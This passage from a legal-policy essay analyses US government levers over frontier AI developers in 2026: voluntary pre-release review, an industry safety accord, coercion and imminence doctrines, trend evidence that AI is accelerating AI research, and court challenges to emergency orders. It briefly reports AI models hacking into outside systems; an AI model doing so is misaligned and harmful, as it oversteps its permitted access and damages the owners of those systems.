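The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on the day of CNBC's report, and K3 largely matched Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Sacks wrote that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down". A quiet request can delay an American model, but not a Chinese one that may soon have the same capabilities. A formal stop order has the same limit, but an official who issues one has to put reasons on record, which others can weigh against the harm of delay.

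The agencies finalised the review framework in August but did not publish it. On 13 October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A rule against sharing would cut off evidence from foreign government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute, which had found weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards.

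Officials have a reasonable argument for keeping the tests secret, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an adversary could learn which abilities worry the government. That doesn't explain why they also withheld the rules on coverage, time limits and objections. Jackson thought emergency powers belonged in statutes partly so that the people affected could learn their rights. Developers outside the framework can't learn theirs because they haven't seen the document.

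### The September accord and the December deadlines

On 29 September Trump signed an order titled *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* and, separately, an agreement with six AI companies. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the order made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI. According to accounts published that week, the order placed no requirements on developers.

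Trump signed the agreement, usually called the accord, with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that the models don't hack into systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and so will an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board will oversee the process.

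The accord's first commitment applies during training, a stage the export-control order did not cover. But the companies do not promise to stop training if the monitoring reveals something alarming. They promise to fix problems, and they decide for themselves what counts as a problem and when they have fixed it.

The administration had more evidence for this step than for the earlier ones. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The *New York Times* reported that day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Such incidents are easier to prove than a trend, yet the administration used them to obtain promises rather than issue an order. *White House unveils 'super intelligence'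 executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court would enforce it. It refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start". Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and the quoted commitments include no penalty for a company that doesn't sign or that violates the accord.

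On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to oversee AI matters. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is one of three vice chairs. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies. Clayton coordinates intelligence agencies and has no general power to regulate software companies, but Ferguson's agency can investigate and sue them.

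The task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on deadlines with them. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

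A company could therefore hire an auditor on 31 December, meet every dated commitment, and release its next model before the auditor had examined anything. The auditors could still help a government that later wanted to use a statutory power, because they would produce evidence from inside the laboratories that officials cannot now collect. But the published terms do not require the companies to send audit reports to the government.

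### Licensing or cooperation

Conner calls the review system "de facto" licensing. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the June order as voluntary in form but stresses how much process it creates, including the classified tests and a review window that the government manages. The German technology site heise online is blunter, saying in *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* that developers have been "voluntold". Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026), published on the day of the signing, pointed readers to an analysis by Frazier and Rozenshtein called "AI Governance by Phone Call", a description that applies even more closely to the later call to Anthropic on 12 June.

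The administration replies that no law requires a developer to take part, that the June order disclaims licensing, and that companies choose their own release dates. This is legally correct, but it is a less convincing description of the choice OpenAI faced in late June.

The two sides disagree about what would happen to a developer that released a powerful model without asking. The review is voluntary, as the administration says, if that developer would face no consequences, but it is compulsory in practice if the developer could expect an is-informed letter. The Anthropic case suggests that officials might send one, but it is weak evidence about the review itself, because Anthropic had cooperated with testing and refused only to withdraw the model afterwards. No developer is publicly known to have skipped the review.

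If the critics are right, the arrangement gives developers less protection than a licence would. Informal approval lacks the safeguards of a licensing statute, which normally states the conditions for approval, requires reasons for a refusal and allows an appeal. It also lacks the security of a licence, which a company can rely on until the government revokes it by a set procedure.

Defenders can fairly answer that the alternative in 2026 was no review, since Congress had passed no licensing law. Thirty days of access lets government testers learn what a model can do before the public uses it. A voluntary system can also begin within months, while a statute might take years. These are good reasons to ask developers for access, but they do not justify keeping the rules secret or threatening to use an unrelated power against developers who refuse.

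### When a request becomes a threat

Officials may lawfully ask, persuade and criticise. The Supreme Court distinguished persuasion from coercion in *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission to protect young people from unsuitable reading. The commission could not ban books or prosecute anyone, but it sent a wholesale distributor at least 35 notices listing publications it found objectionable. It thanked the firm for its cooperation and mentioned its own duty to recommend prosecutions for obscenity. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what the firm had done in response. The distributor stopped selling the listed publications and returned its unsold copies.

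The state argued that the distributor had been free to ignore the notices. The Court held, eight to one, that the commission had violated the Constitution. It reasoned that people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution, and that the commission had suppressed books without giving anyone a hearing or involving a judge.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered to overlook some breaches of insurance law by the insurance market Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the claim proceed. The test is whether an official's conduct, seen in context, could reasonably convey a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. The justices considered Vullo's words and tone, her power over the insurers, how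 the insurers understood her message, and whether she had mentioned consequences. Vullo could enforce insurance law against real breaches, but she could not use that power to punish or suppress the group's advocacy. The group won little in practice, because in 2025 an appeals court held that the law had not been clear enough in 2018 to make her personally liable.

On those factors, the demand of 12 June looks coercive. Officials set a 90-minute deadline, the Commerce Department had direct power over the company, and the consequences followed the same afternoon. The request to OpenAI is harder to judge because its wording is not public, but a company that had just seen Fable 5 go offline could reasonably have taken even a polite request as a threat. The accord looks more like persuasion, although Ferguson's presence would count against the government if he ever mentioned in a meeting that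 he can sue the signatories.

Both cases concern speech, however, so a developer would first have to show that releasing a model is speech. It could cite *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a professor wanted to publish encryption programs online despite export controls. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning is harder to apply to model weights, which no human can read. Even if a court accepted the comparison, officials would say they wanted to check the model's hacking ability, not suppress its opinions.

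If a release is not speech, *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* do not help the developer. The developer would have to argue that an agency had imposed a requirement without statutory authority, but judges usually review only an agency's final decisions, and a telephone call is rarely a final decision. Officials also do not break the law merely by mentioning a power they really have. The Commerce Department may warn a company that it is considering requiring an export licence because of a genuine risk of diversion. Its legal position would be much weaker if it used the same warning to obtain computing power or a change of safety policy.

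In both cases, the businesses under pressure (the distributor and the insurers) gave in, and the publishers and the gun group sued. Legion LegalTech, a customer of an AI company, could challenge the June export controls because the government had issued a formal order. A hospital that was left off a list of trusted partners after a private conversation between officials and the developer would first have to prove that the officials had made the choice. Social-media users failed on a similar point in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) because they could not show that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, would probably cause future removals of their posts.

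## Imminence requirements and warnings drawn from trends

A government often has to show that a danger is imminent before it can issue a formal order. The word appears in laws on mines and consumer products, in the European Convention's case law on emergencies, and in Anthropic's draft bill on frontier AI. Imminence concerns timing and is separate from the severity or likelihood of the harm, but lawyers use the word in at least three senses. It can mean that harm is about to happen, that a risk exists now even if the injury comes much later, or that this is the last chance to prevent the harm. The value of a trend-based warning depends heavily on which sense a statute adopts.

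### Harm about to happen

American incitement law uses the narrowest sense of imminence. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had told a rally that there might have to be some "revengeance" against the government. The Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech is directed to producing "imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. Four years later, in *Hess v. Indiana*, the Court overturned the conviction of an anti-war protester who had said, as police cleared a road, that the crowd would take the street later. The Court held that, at worst, he had advocated illegal action "at some indefinite future time".

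### A present risk of later harm

Environmental law has to deal with harm that arrives slowly. The Reserve Mining Company began processing iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, in 1955, and eventually discharged about 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior, which supplied drinking water to Duluth and other towns. The federal government and three states sued, arguing that the waste contained fibres like those of asbestos, which causes cancer in workers who inhale it, usually after at least twenty years. After a 139-day trial, Judge Miles Lord ordered the company on 20 April 1974 to stop the discharges immediately, which closed the plant.

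An appeals court suspended the order two days later. Its judges criticised Lord's position that "all uncertainties should be resolved in favor of health safety" (Environmental Law Reporter, 1974).

In *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (March 1975), the full Eighth Circuit found that nobody had shown harm to be more likely than not and that the danger was "not imminent". The judges gave weight to a study that found virtually no fibres from the plant in tissue from dead Duluth residents who had drunk the water for at least 15 years. But the court's own medical expert, Arnold Brown, testified that he could not accept a known human carcinogen in the water "with equanimity" until someone established a safe level. The judges held that this "reasonable medical concern" justified an order to end the discharges on reasonable terms.

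Timing therefore affected what the government could order, but not whether it could act. Immediate closure would have stopped a plant that produced 12 per cent of the nation's iron ore, according to Resources' *Compromise on taconite*. The judges instead gave the company time to move its waste to a site on land. Unless the parties settled their dispute over the site, the dumping had to end by 7 July 1977, more than three years after Lord's order, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Reserve Mining Co* (1976).

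Congress went further in the main hazardous-waste statute, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act. Section 7003 lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) act when waste "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment". The word "may" lowers the proof required, and only the endangerment, not the injury, must be imminent. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), the Supreme Court read the same phrase in a neighbouring section to require a threat that is "present now", although people may not feel its impact until later. Trilling (1981) counted 61 federal lawsuits under the Act, 59 of which alleged an imminent and substantial endangerment.

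### How Ethyl weighed probability against severity

The leading case on acting before anyone has proved harm concerned leaded petrol. The Clean Air Act let the EPA restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to cut lead over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. Scientists knew lead was poisonous in high doses, but people also absorbed it from food and old paint, so nobody could isolate the damage from exhaust fumes. The manufacturers argued that the agency had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable.

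In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), five of nine D.C. Circuit judges rejected both arguments. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that danger consists of "reciprocal elements" of probability and severity, so the worse the harm, the less probability an agency has to show. To take invented numbers, a 50 per cent chance of 2,000 deaths and a 1 per cent chance of 100,000 deaths both give 1,000 expected deaths. An official could treat the two dangers as comparable under Wright's reasoning, though he did not reduce the test to arithmetic.

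He also wrote that an agency may draw conclusions from "trends among facts" and "theoretical projections from imperfect data", but not from "hunches or wild guesses". This may be the most helpful passage in American case law for an official relying on trends in AI progress.

But the decision has limits that such an official might overlook. The EPA had found a "significant" risk, and it phased lead down instead of banning it. It had also spent nearly three years on the rule, held public hearings, and published three documents on the health evidence. Above all, the phrase "will endanger" does not require the danger to be imminent. Wright let severity make up for low probability, but he did not decide whether it could also justify acting on a harm far in the future. The EPA later cited *Ethyl* as some support for acting before any harm occurs, in guidance on its emergency power under the Clean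 Air Act. That power does require an imminent endangerment, so the agency evidently thought the reasoning applied there too.

### The last chance to prevent harm

The third sense comes from the law of war. In 1837 British forces crossed into New York and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that self-defence required a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers still quote him when a state strikes first. However, the UN Charter recognises self-defence only "if an armed attack occurs", and some scholars think this wording rules out all anticipatory strikes.

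Missiles and terrorist groups made Webster's test hard to apply because the victim might never see the final preparations. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed that states also consider the likely scale of the attack and whether they would have another opportunity to act effectively. The British government endorsed his approach in 2017. Under this reading, an attack can be imminent even if its date is unknown, provided that waiting would leave the victim unable to stop it.

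Israel had made a version of the argument in 1981, when it bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. It said it had to strike before the reactor started up, because a later attack would spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. Iraq did not yet have a bomb, and the Council's members would not treat a growing capability as an attack.

These rules govern states and would not bind an agency that wanted to stop an American developer. They matter here because people worried about self-accelerating AI need the last-chance argument more often than any other.

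### What OpenAI's loss data measured

A striking AI trend published in 2026 concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. For each word or piece of a word, a tester takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next piece. The loss is the average of these figures, and lower is better.

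On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published loss figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, conceded that the figures would help competitors, which is some reason to believe them. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis from the AI evaluation group METR, then fitted a line with one bend to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a new model gave to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2 per cent a year before the bend and about 17 per cent a year after it.

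The steep part of the line covers only about nine months. The measurement also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and follow instructions. Anthropic's chief science officer points this out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. The omission is serious because OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

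A developer's lawyer could also object that the sample of code was small, and that differences in data and in how models divide text make scores hard to compare between companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises both problems and reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Two broader capability indexes show no matching bend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively explains this mismatch by suggesting that models differ in how well they use longer answers.

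The data also don't show what caused the change. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the bend was a one-time catch-up and is not evidence that AI is accelerating its own development.

### Measurements of AI doing AI research

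METR examined that question more directly at Anthropic, where its investigators saw internal data. They found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing research, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

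Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold is met, roughly, when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it. A statement to investors is better evidence than a blog post because misleading them can bring a lawsuit, but that risk also means companies often list more risks than they expect to materialise.

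Cotra also estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Chips account for part of AI progress, so if better software alone doubled the overall pace, software must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. Software progress depends on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the labour speed-up is roughly the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra then raised the estimate to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find.

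Staff at Anthropic informally reported a roughly twelvefold speed-up, but such reports are poor evidence. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge this kind of effect. Output counts are more reliable but harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. One METR researcher inferred from this only that individual researchers were more than twice as productive, according to METR's *Notes*.

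The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up about twofold, once, at different times. OpenAI's jump came in 2024 with reasoning models, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's jump in late 2025 might have come from the same change in training methods, made later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, although one of its four measures showed none.

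An official who had to prove only that Anthropic's progress had sped up could probably do so by a preponderance of the evidence, since even the low end of METR's range is above one. AI's contribution is harder to prove while the best evidence is hidden. None of these measurements shows when any harm would occur.

### Trend evidence under each sense of imminence

Trends would do little to help an official who must show that harm is imminent. Nobody has established how trends or test scores relate to a catastrophe, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of training loss. The official would also need a test result or an incident.

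The present-risk sense is more promising, particularly with the words "may present". But Reserve Mining's opponents could cite studies of asbestos workers showing that the fibres caused cancer, and AI officials mostly lack comparable evidence of harm. The open question in that case was whether people in Duluth were swallowing enough fibres. With frontier AI, the trend shows exposure rising, but the harm itself is in dispute. The OpenAI models that hacked outside systems in 2026 provide some evidence of harm, though far short of a catastrophe. Together with METR's findings, that might amount to a reasonable concern. Under the approach taken in *Reserve Mining* and *Ethyl*, such a concern would more readily support compulsory testing, stronger security or a phased limit on training than an immediate shutdown.

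If the legal test is whether this is the government's last chance to act, the speed of AI progress becomes directly relevant. But rising capability alone does not meet that test, because a company can normally halt a training run on any day. An official would have to explain why a later order would fail. The developer might lose control of the model, a thief might copy its weights, or AI might advance faster than the government's procedures allow it to respond. Trends are relevant mainly to the last of these reasons.

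### An invented example

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 16 times today's capability, which is four doublings away. The doublings take 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 months. The law allows a stop order only when officials expect harm within one month, and they forecast by assuming that every remaining doubling will take as long as the latest one.

| Month | Capability | Latest doubling | Forecast time to danger | Actual time to danger | Trigger met? |
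|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2× | 4 months | 12 months | 3.5 months | No |
| 6 | 4× | 2 months | 4 months | 1.5 months | No |
| 7 | 8× | 1 month | 1 month | 0.5 months | Yes |
| 7.5 | 16× | 0.5 months | None | None | Too late |

At month 6 the officials think they have four months, but they have six weeks. They may first act at month 7, about two weeks before the danger arrives. This assumes they can measure capability instantly, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that measurement gets harder as models improve.

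A better forecast would be of limited help, because the law requires officials to wait until danger is a month away, however much they know. Officials who correctly foresaw each doubling would meet the trigger only at month 6.5. If an effective order took two months to prepare, they would have to start by month 5.5, a month before the trigger.

A last-chance rule would permit that early start. But by month 5.5 officials would have seen only one complete doubling, which took four months, and would have little evidence of acceleration. They could act in time under the rule only if they persuaded a court to accept a theory of why progress was about to speed up.

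### Why a strict requirement may still be right

Developers would object that the example assumes its conclusion. If the doublings kept halving in length, capability would become infinite at month 8, so the pattern has to break before then. Suppose it breaks at month 6 and doublings go back to taking four months. The danger then arrives at month 14, and officials who stopped the company at month 6 acted eight months early. If progress stops at eight times today's capability, the danger never arrives and the intervention was unnecessary.

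AI trends have both slowed down and sped up. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but that measure didn't capture the gains from reasoning models. In *METR Time Horizons*, the estimated time it takes for the length of task models can complete to double falls from seven months to about three and a half. METR had noted a possible speed-up earlier, but only six data points supported it. A court could reasonably hesitate to close a business based on forecasts of this kind.

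Free-speech law gives a better reason for caution. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of eleven Communist Party leaders by asking whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justified restricting speech. This resembles Wright's reasoning in *Ethyl*. Because the feared evil, the violent overthrow of the government, was so grave, prosecutors did not have to show it was near. The strict test in *Brandenburg* later displaced this approach in practice. An AI catastrophe could be graver still, and an official allowed to multiply an enormous harm by a small, disputed probability could justify almost any order.

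That argument is strong against closing a company indefinitely because of a trend, but much weaker against a short pause. Suppose officials in the example ordered a thirty-day halt at month 6. The developer would lose thirty days if the trend then flattened, but if it continued, officials would gain thirty days to test a model that was six weeks from becoming dangerous.

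## What courts check when a company challenges an emergency order

No court has yet ruled on a stop order against an AI developer. The closest guide is a pair of lawsuits that Anthropic filed on 9 March 2026, after the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon relied on two statutes with different routes of appeal, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The company won *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) in the Northern District of California on 27 August. About four weeks later, it lost *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) in the D.C. Circuit by two votes to one.

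The formal designation barred Anthropic from defence contracts but did not stop it from training models. Officials have more freedom in choosing suppliers than in closing a business, so judges would probably examine a stop order more strictly.

### Acting first and hearing the company later

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take liberty or property without due process, which normally means notice and a chance to reply beforehand. Emergencies are an exception. A federal law on strip mining lets inspectors halt a mine immediately if it puts the public in imminent danger. Mine operators argued that they were entitled to a hearing first, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected their claim in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) because such situations call for swift action. The government's case was stronger because the law gave inspectors fairly specific criteria and required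 officials to answer a request for temporary relief within five days.

In less obvious cases, judges use the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a dispute over disability benefits. They weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the burden those safeguards would place on the government.

The risk of a mistake decided much of the California case. The Pentagon had warned in a four-page memorandum that Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic could have explained that it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government later offered no evidence to the contrary. Judge Rita Lin also found no urgency. Hegseth had allowed six months for the transition away from Claude. However, the government's lawyer had told the appeals court that the Pentagon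 passed over milder measures because it had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The D.C. Circuit majority thought it was enough that the Pentagon notified Anthropic promptly after the decision and then let it contest the exclusion. The statute in that case expressly allows officials to delay notice for an "urgent national security interest".

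A developer under a stop order could easily show that it had lost something the Constitution protects, because it could no longer use its own computers as it wished. A company harmed only by a damaging label can fail to show such a loss. The drone maker DJI failed in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (opinion by Judge Garcia, 2026) because it still led its market years after the Pentagon first listed it as a Chinese military company.

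If the government bases an emergency order on an upward trend that officials have watched for six months, it will struggle to explain why it could not give the company two days to respond.

### Asking a judge to suspend the order

A lawsuit can take months, so the company will ask for a preliminary injunction, which suspends the order until the court decides the case. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the company must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction serves the public interest. In *Winter*, the Supreme Court lifted limits on naval sonar training that might have injured whales. The Court assumed the injury was irreparable but held that the Navy's need to train outweighed it.

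Anthropic's two requests show how much the last two factors matter. On 26 March the Northern District of California (2026) granted an injunction, finding that the measures were probably unlawful and were causing irreparable harm. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused a similar request. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

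The California injunction came 17 days after Anthropic sued, and the D.C. Circuit took 28 days to rule on the emergency motion. Lutnick's June export controls lasted 18 days. A judge can sometimes issue a temporary restraining order within hours, but if a company fails to get one, a thirty-day emergency order may almost expire before any court rules on it.

### Who interprets the statute

For forty years, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, until the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still give weight to an agency's view, particularly if the agency has held it consistently. Inconsistency would weaken the Commerce Department's case for controlling remote access to models, because its published opinions on cloud software had supported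 the opposite reading of the law since 2009.

*Loper Bright* left an exception for laws in which Congress gives an agency discretion, for example by using a word such as "appropriate". A judge then checks only that the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion and reasoned sensibly. A court would therefore decide for itself whether a data centre is a "facility" under the Defense Production Act, but it would give the president much more room to judge whether an order was "appropriate to promote the national defense".

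Differences in the statutes' wording may partly explain Anthropic's opposite results. The statute in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system. Lin held that the law was aimed at covert acts, and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. The statute in the D.C. Circuit case covers "any person" and a longer list of ways to disrupt a product. The majority pointed out that restrictions built into Claude had already stopped it from performing tasks for government users.

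A court's independent interpretation of the law does not always help the company. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own statements described different threats. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

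### Reasons and evidence

Even if the statute covers the order, the company can argue that the decision was arbitrary. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court sets aside a decision if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

Lin found several such faults. Emil Michael, an official who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote the risk assessment, although regulations assigned it to the Pentagon's intelligence under secretary. He finished it one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. During the lawsuit, the government changed its main reason from a shutdown in mid-operation to tampering with future versions. Hegseth also declared, as the statute required, that no milder measure would work, but nothing in the file discussed milder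 measures.

Courts are less demanding about the evidence itself. They ask whether substantial evidence supports each finding, and the DJI case shows how little evidence can be enough. The Pentagon had to show that DJI received Chinese state assistance. It cited a news article saying that companies with a certain official status get subsidies and tax breaks, and that DJI had this status. The court accepted the inference that DJI received these benefits. But it ruled for DJI on a separate finding, that the company contributed to China's defence industry, because the government had blacked out its whole explanation for the finding and the unclassified file did not support it.

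Some orders are not subject to this review. The Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to the president, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts export-control decisions from the first act's review provisions. A developer that received another is-informed letter would mainly have to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, because showing that the decision was poorly reasoned would not be enough to win.

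### Deference on national security

Judges defer most to officials' predictions about foreign threats. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), American activists wanted to teach Kurdish and Tamil groups how to pursue their aims peacefully through international law. The government had listed the groups as terrorist organisations, and the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a ban on such help. It accepted the government's view that even peaceful training could free a group's resources for violence, and said that officials trying to prevent imminent harm need not "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle".

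In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to uphold restrictions on entry from several mostly Muslim countries. The statute required only that the president "finds" that admitting certain foreigners would harm the national interest. The majority doubted that he had to explain this finding in detail. It upheld the policy despite his earlier statements about Muslims because security concerns could plausibly justify it.

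Neither case applies well to an American laboratory. *Hawaii* was about foreigners seeking entry, over whom presidents have unusually wide power. In *Holder*, Congress and the executive had reached the same judgement about foreign groups. The Court expressly declined to say that Congress could also ban such support for domestic organisations.

When courts defer to officials, they also assume that the officials have given their real reason. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the commerce secretary's explanation was contrived. In *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, Tuli (2026) argues that courts should separate genuine security judgements from pretexts in the same way. Lin did so, noting that the Pentagon had kept seeking a contract with the company it was calling a danger.

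Courts face a harder problem in AI cases when officials are sincere but don't know much. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority treated the Pentagon's uncertainty about Claude's behaviour as a point in the government's favour. Lin thought this uncertainty proved little about Anthropic, since the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model. Her point seems right for a designation aimed at one supplier, but it would carry less weight against an order that treated every frontier developer alike.

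### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment also requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. A seizure usually qualifies. The government took over the Pewee Coal Company's mine in 1943 to avert a strike, and in 1951 the Supreme Court made it pay $2,241 for losses from running the mine. The owners of the wartime gold mines got nothing because officials had closed the mines without taking possession of them.

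Courts generally apply *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978) to decide whether a halt is a taking. They consider the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. Temporary halts rarely count as takings. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. In *Hodel*, it held that merely enacting the strip-mining law took nobody's property, because owners could still make economically viable use of their land.

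If a thirty-day order leaves 60,000 chips idle at a cost of $86 million, a developer worth $500 billion loses less than 0.02 per cent of its value. An order to hand over the weights would be easier to challenge, because the Court has treated trade secrets as property since *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). In either case, a successful claim brings the developer money later but does not lift the order.

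### Whether a model is speech

Free-speech law could give a developer much stronger protection, but only if its model or the model's answers count as speech. The closest precedents concern computer code. The courts in *Junger v. Daley* and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) both accepted that code can be speech. But the *Corley* court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

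A model's answers look more like speech than its unreadable weights do, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's answers were speech, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide. Users may have a better claim than the developer, since the First Amendment also protects people who want to receive information. According to the Harvard Law Review essay on the June order, export rules already exempt widely disseminated software, partly to protect such access. That exemption fits published weights better than those of Fable 5, which Anthropic kept on its own servers.

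If models are speech, the government's reason for an order determines how strictly a court reviews it. An order that targets a model for its political opinions would face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means. An order based on the model's hacking ability would probably face intermediate scrutiny. The government would need an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and the order could not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court used that test in January 2025 when it upheld the law on TikTok, and it deferred to the government's predictions that China might exploit the app's data.

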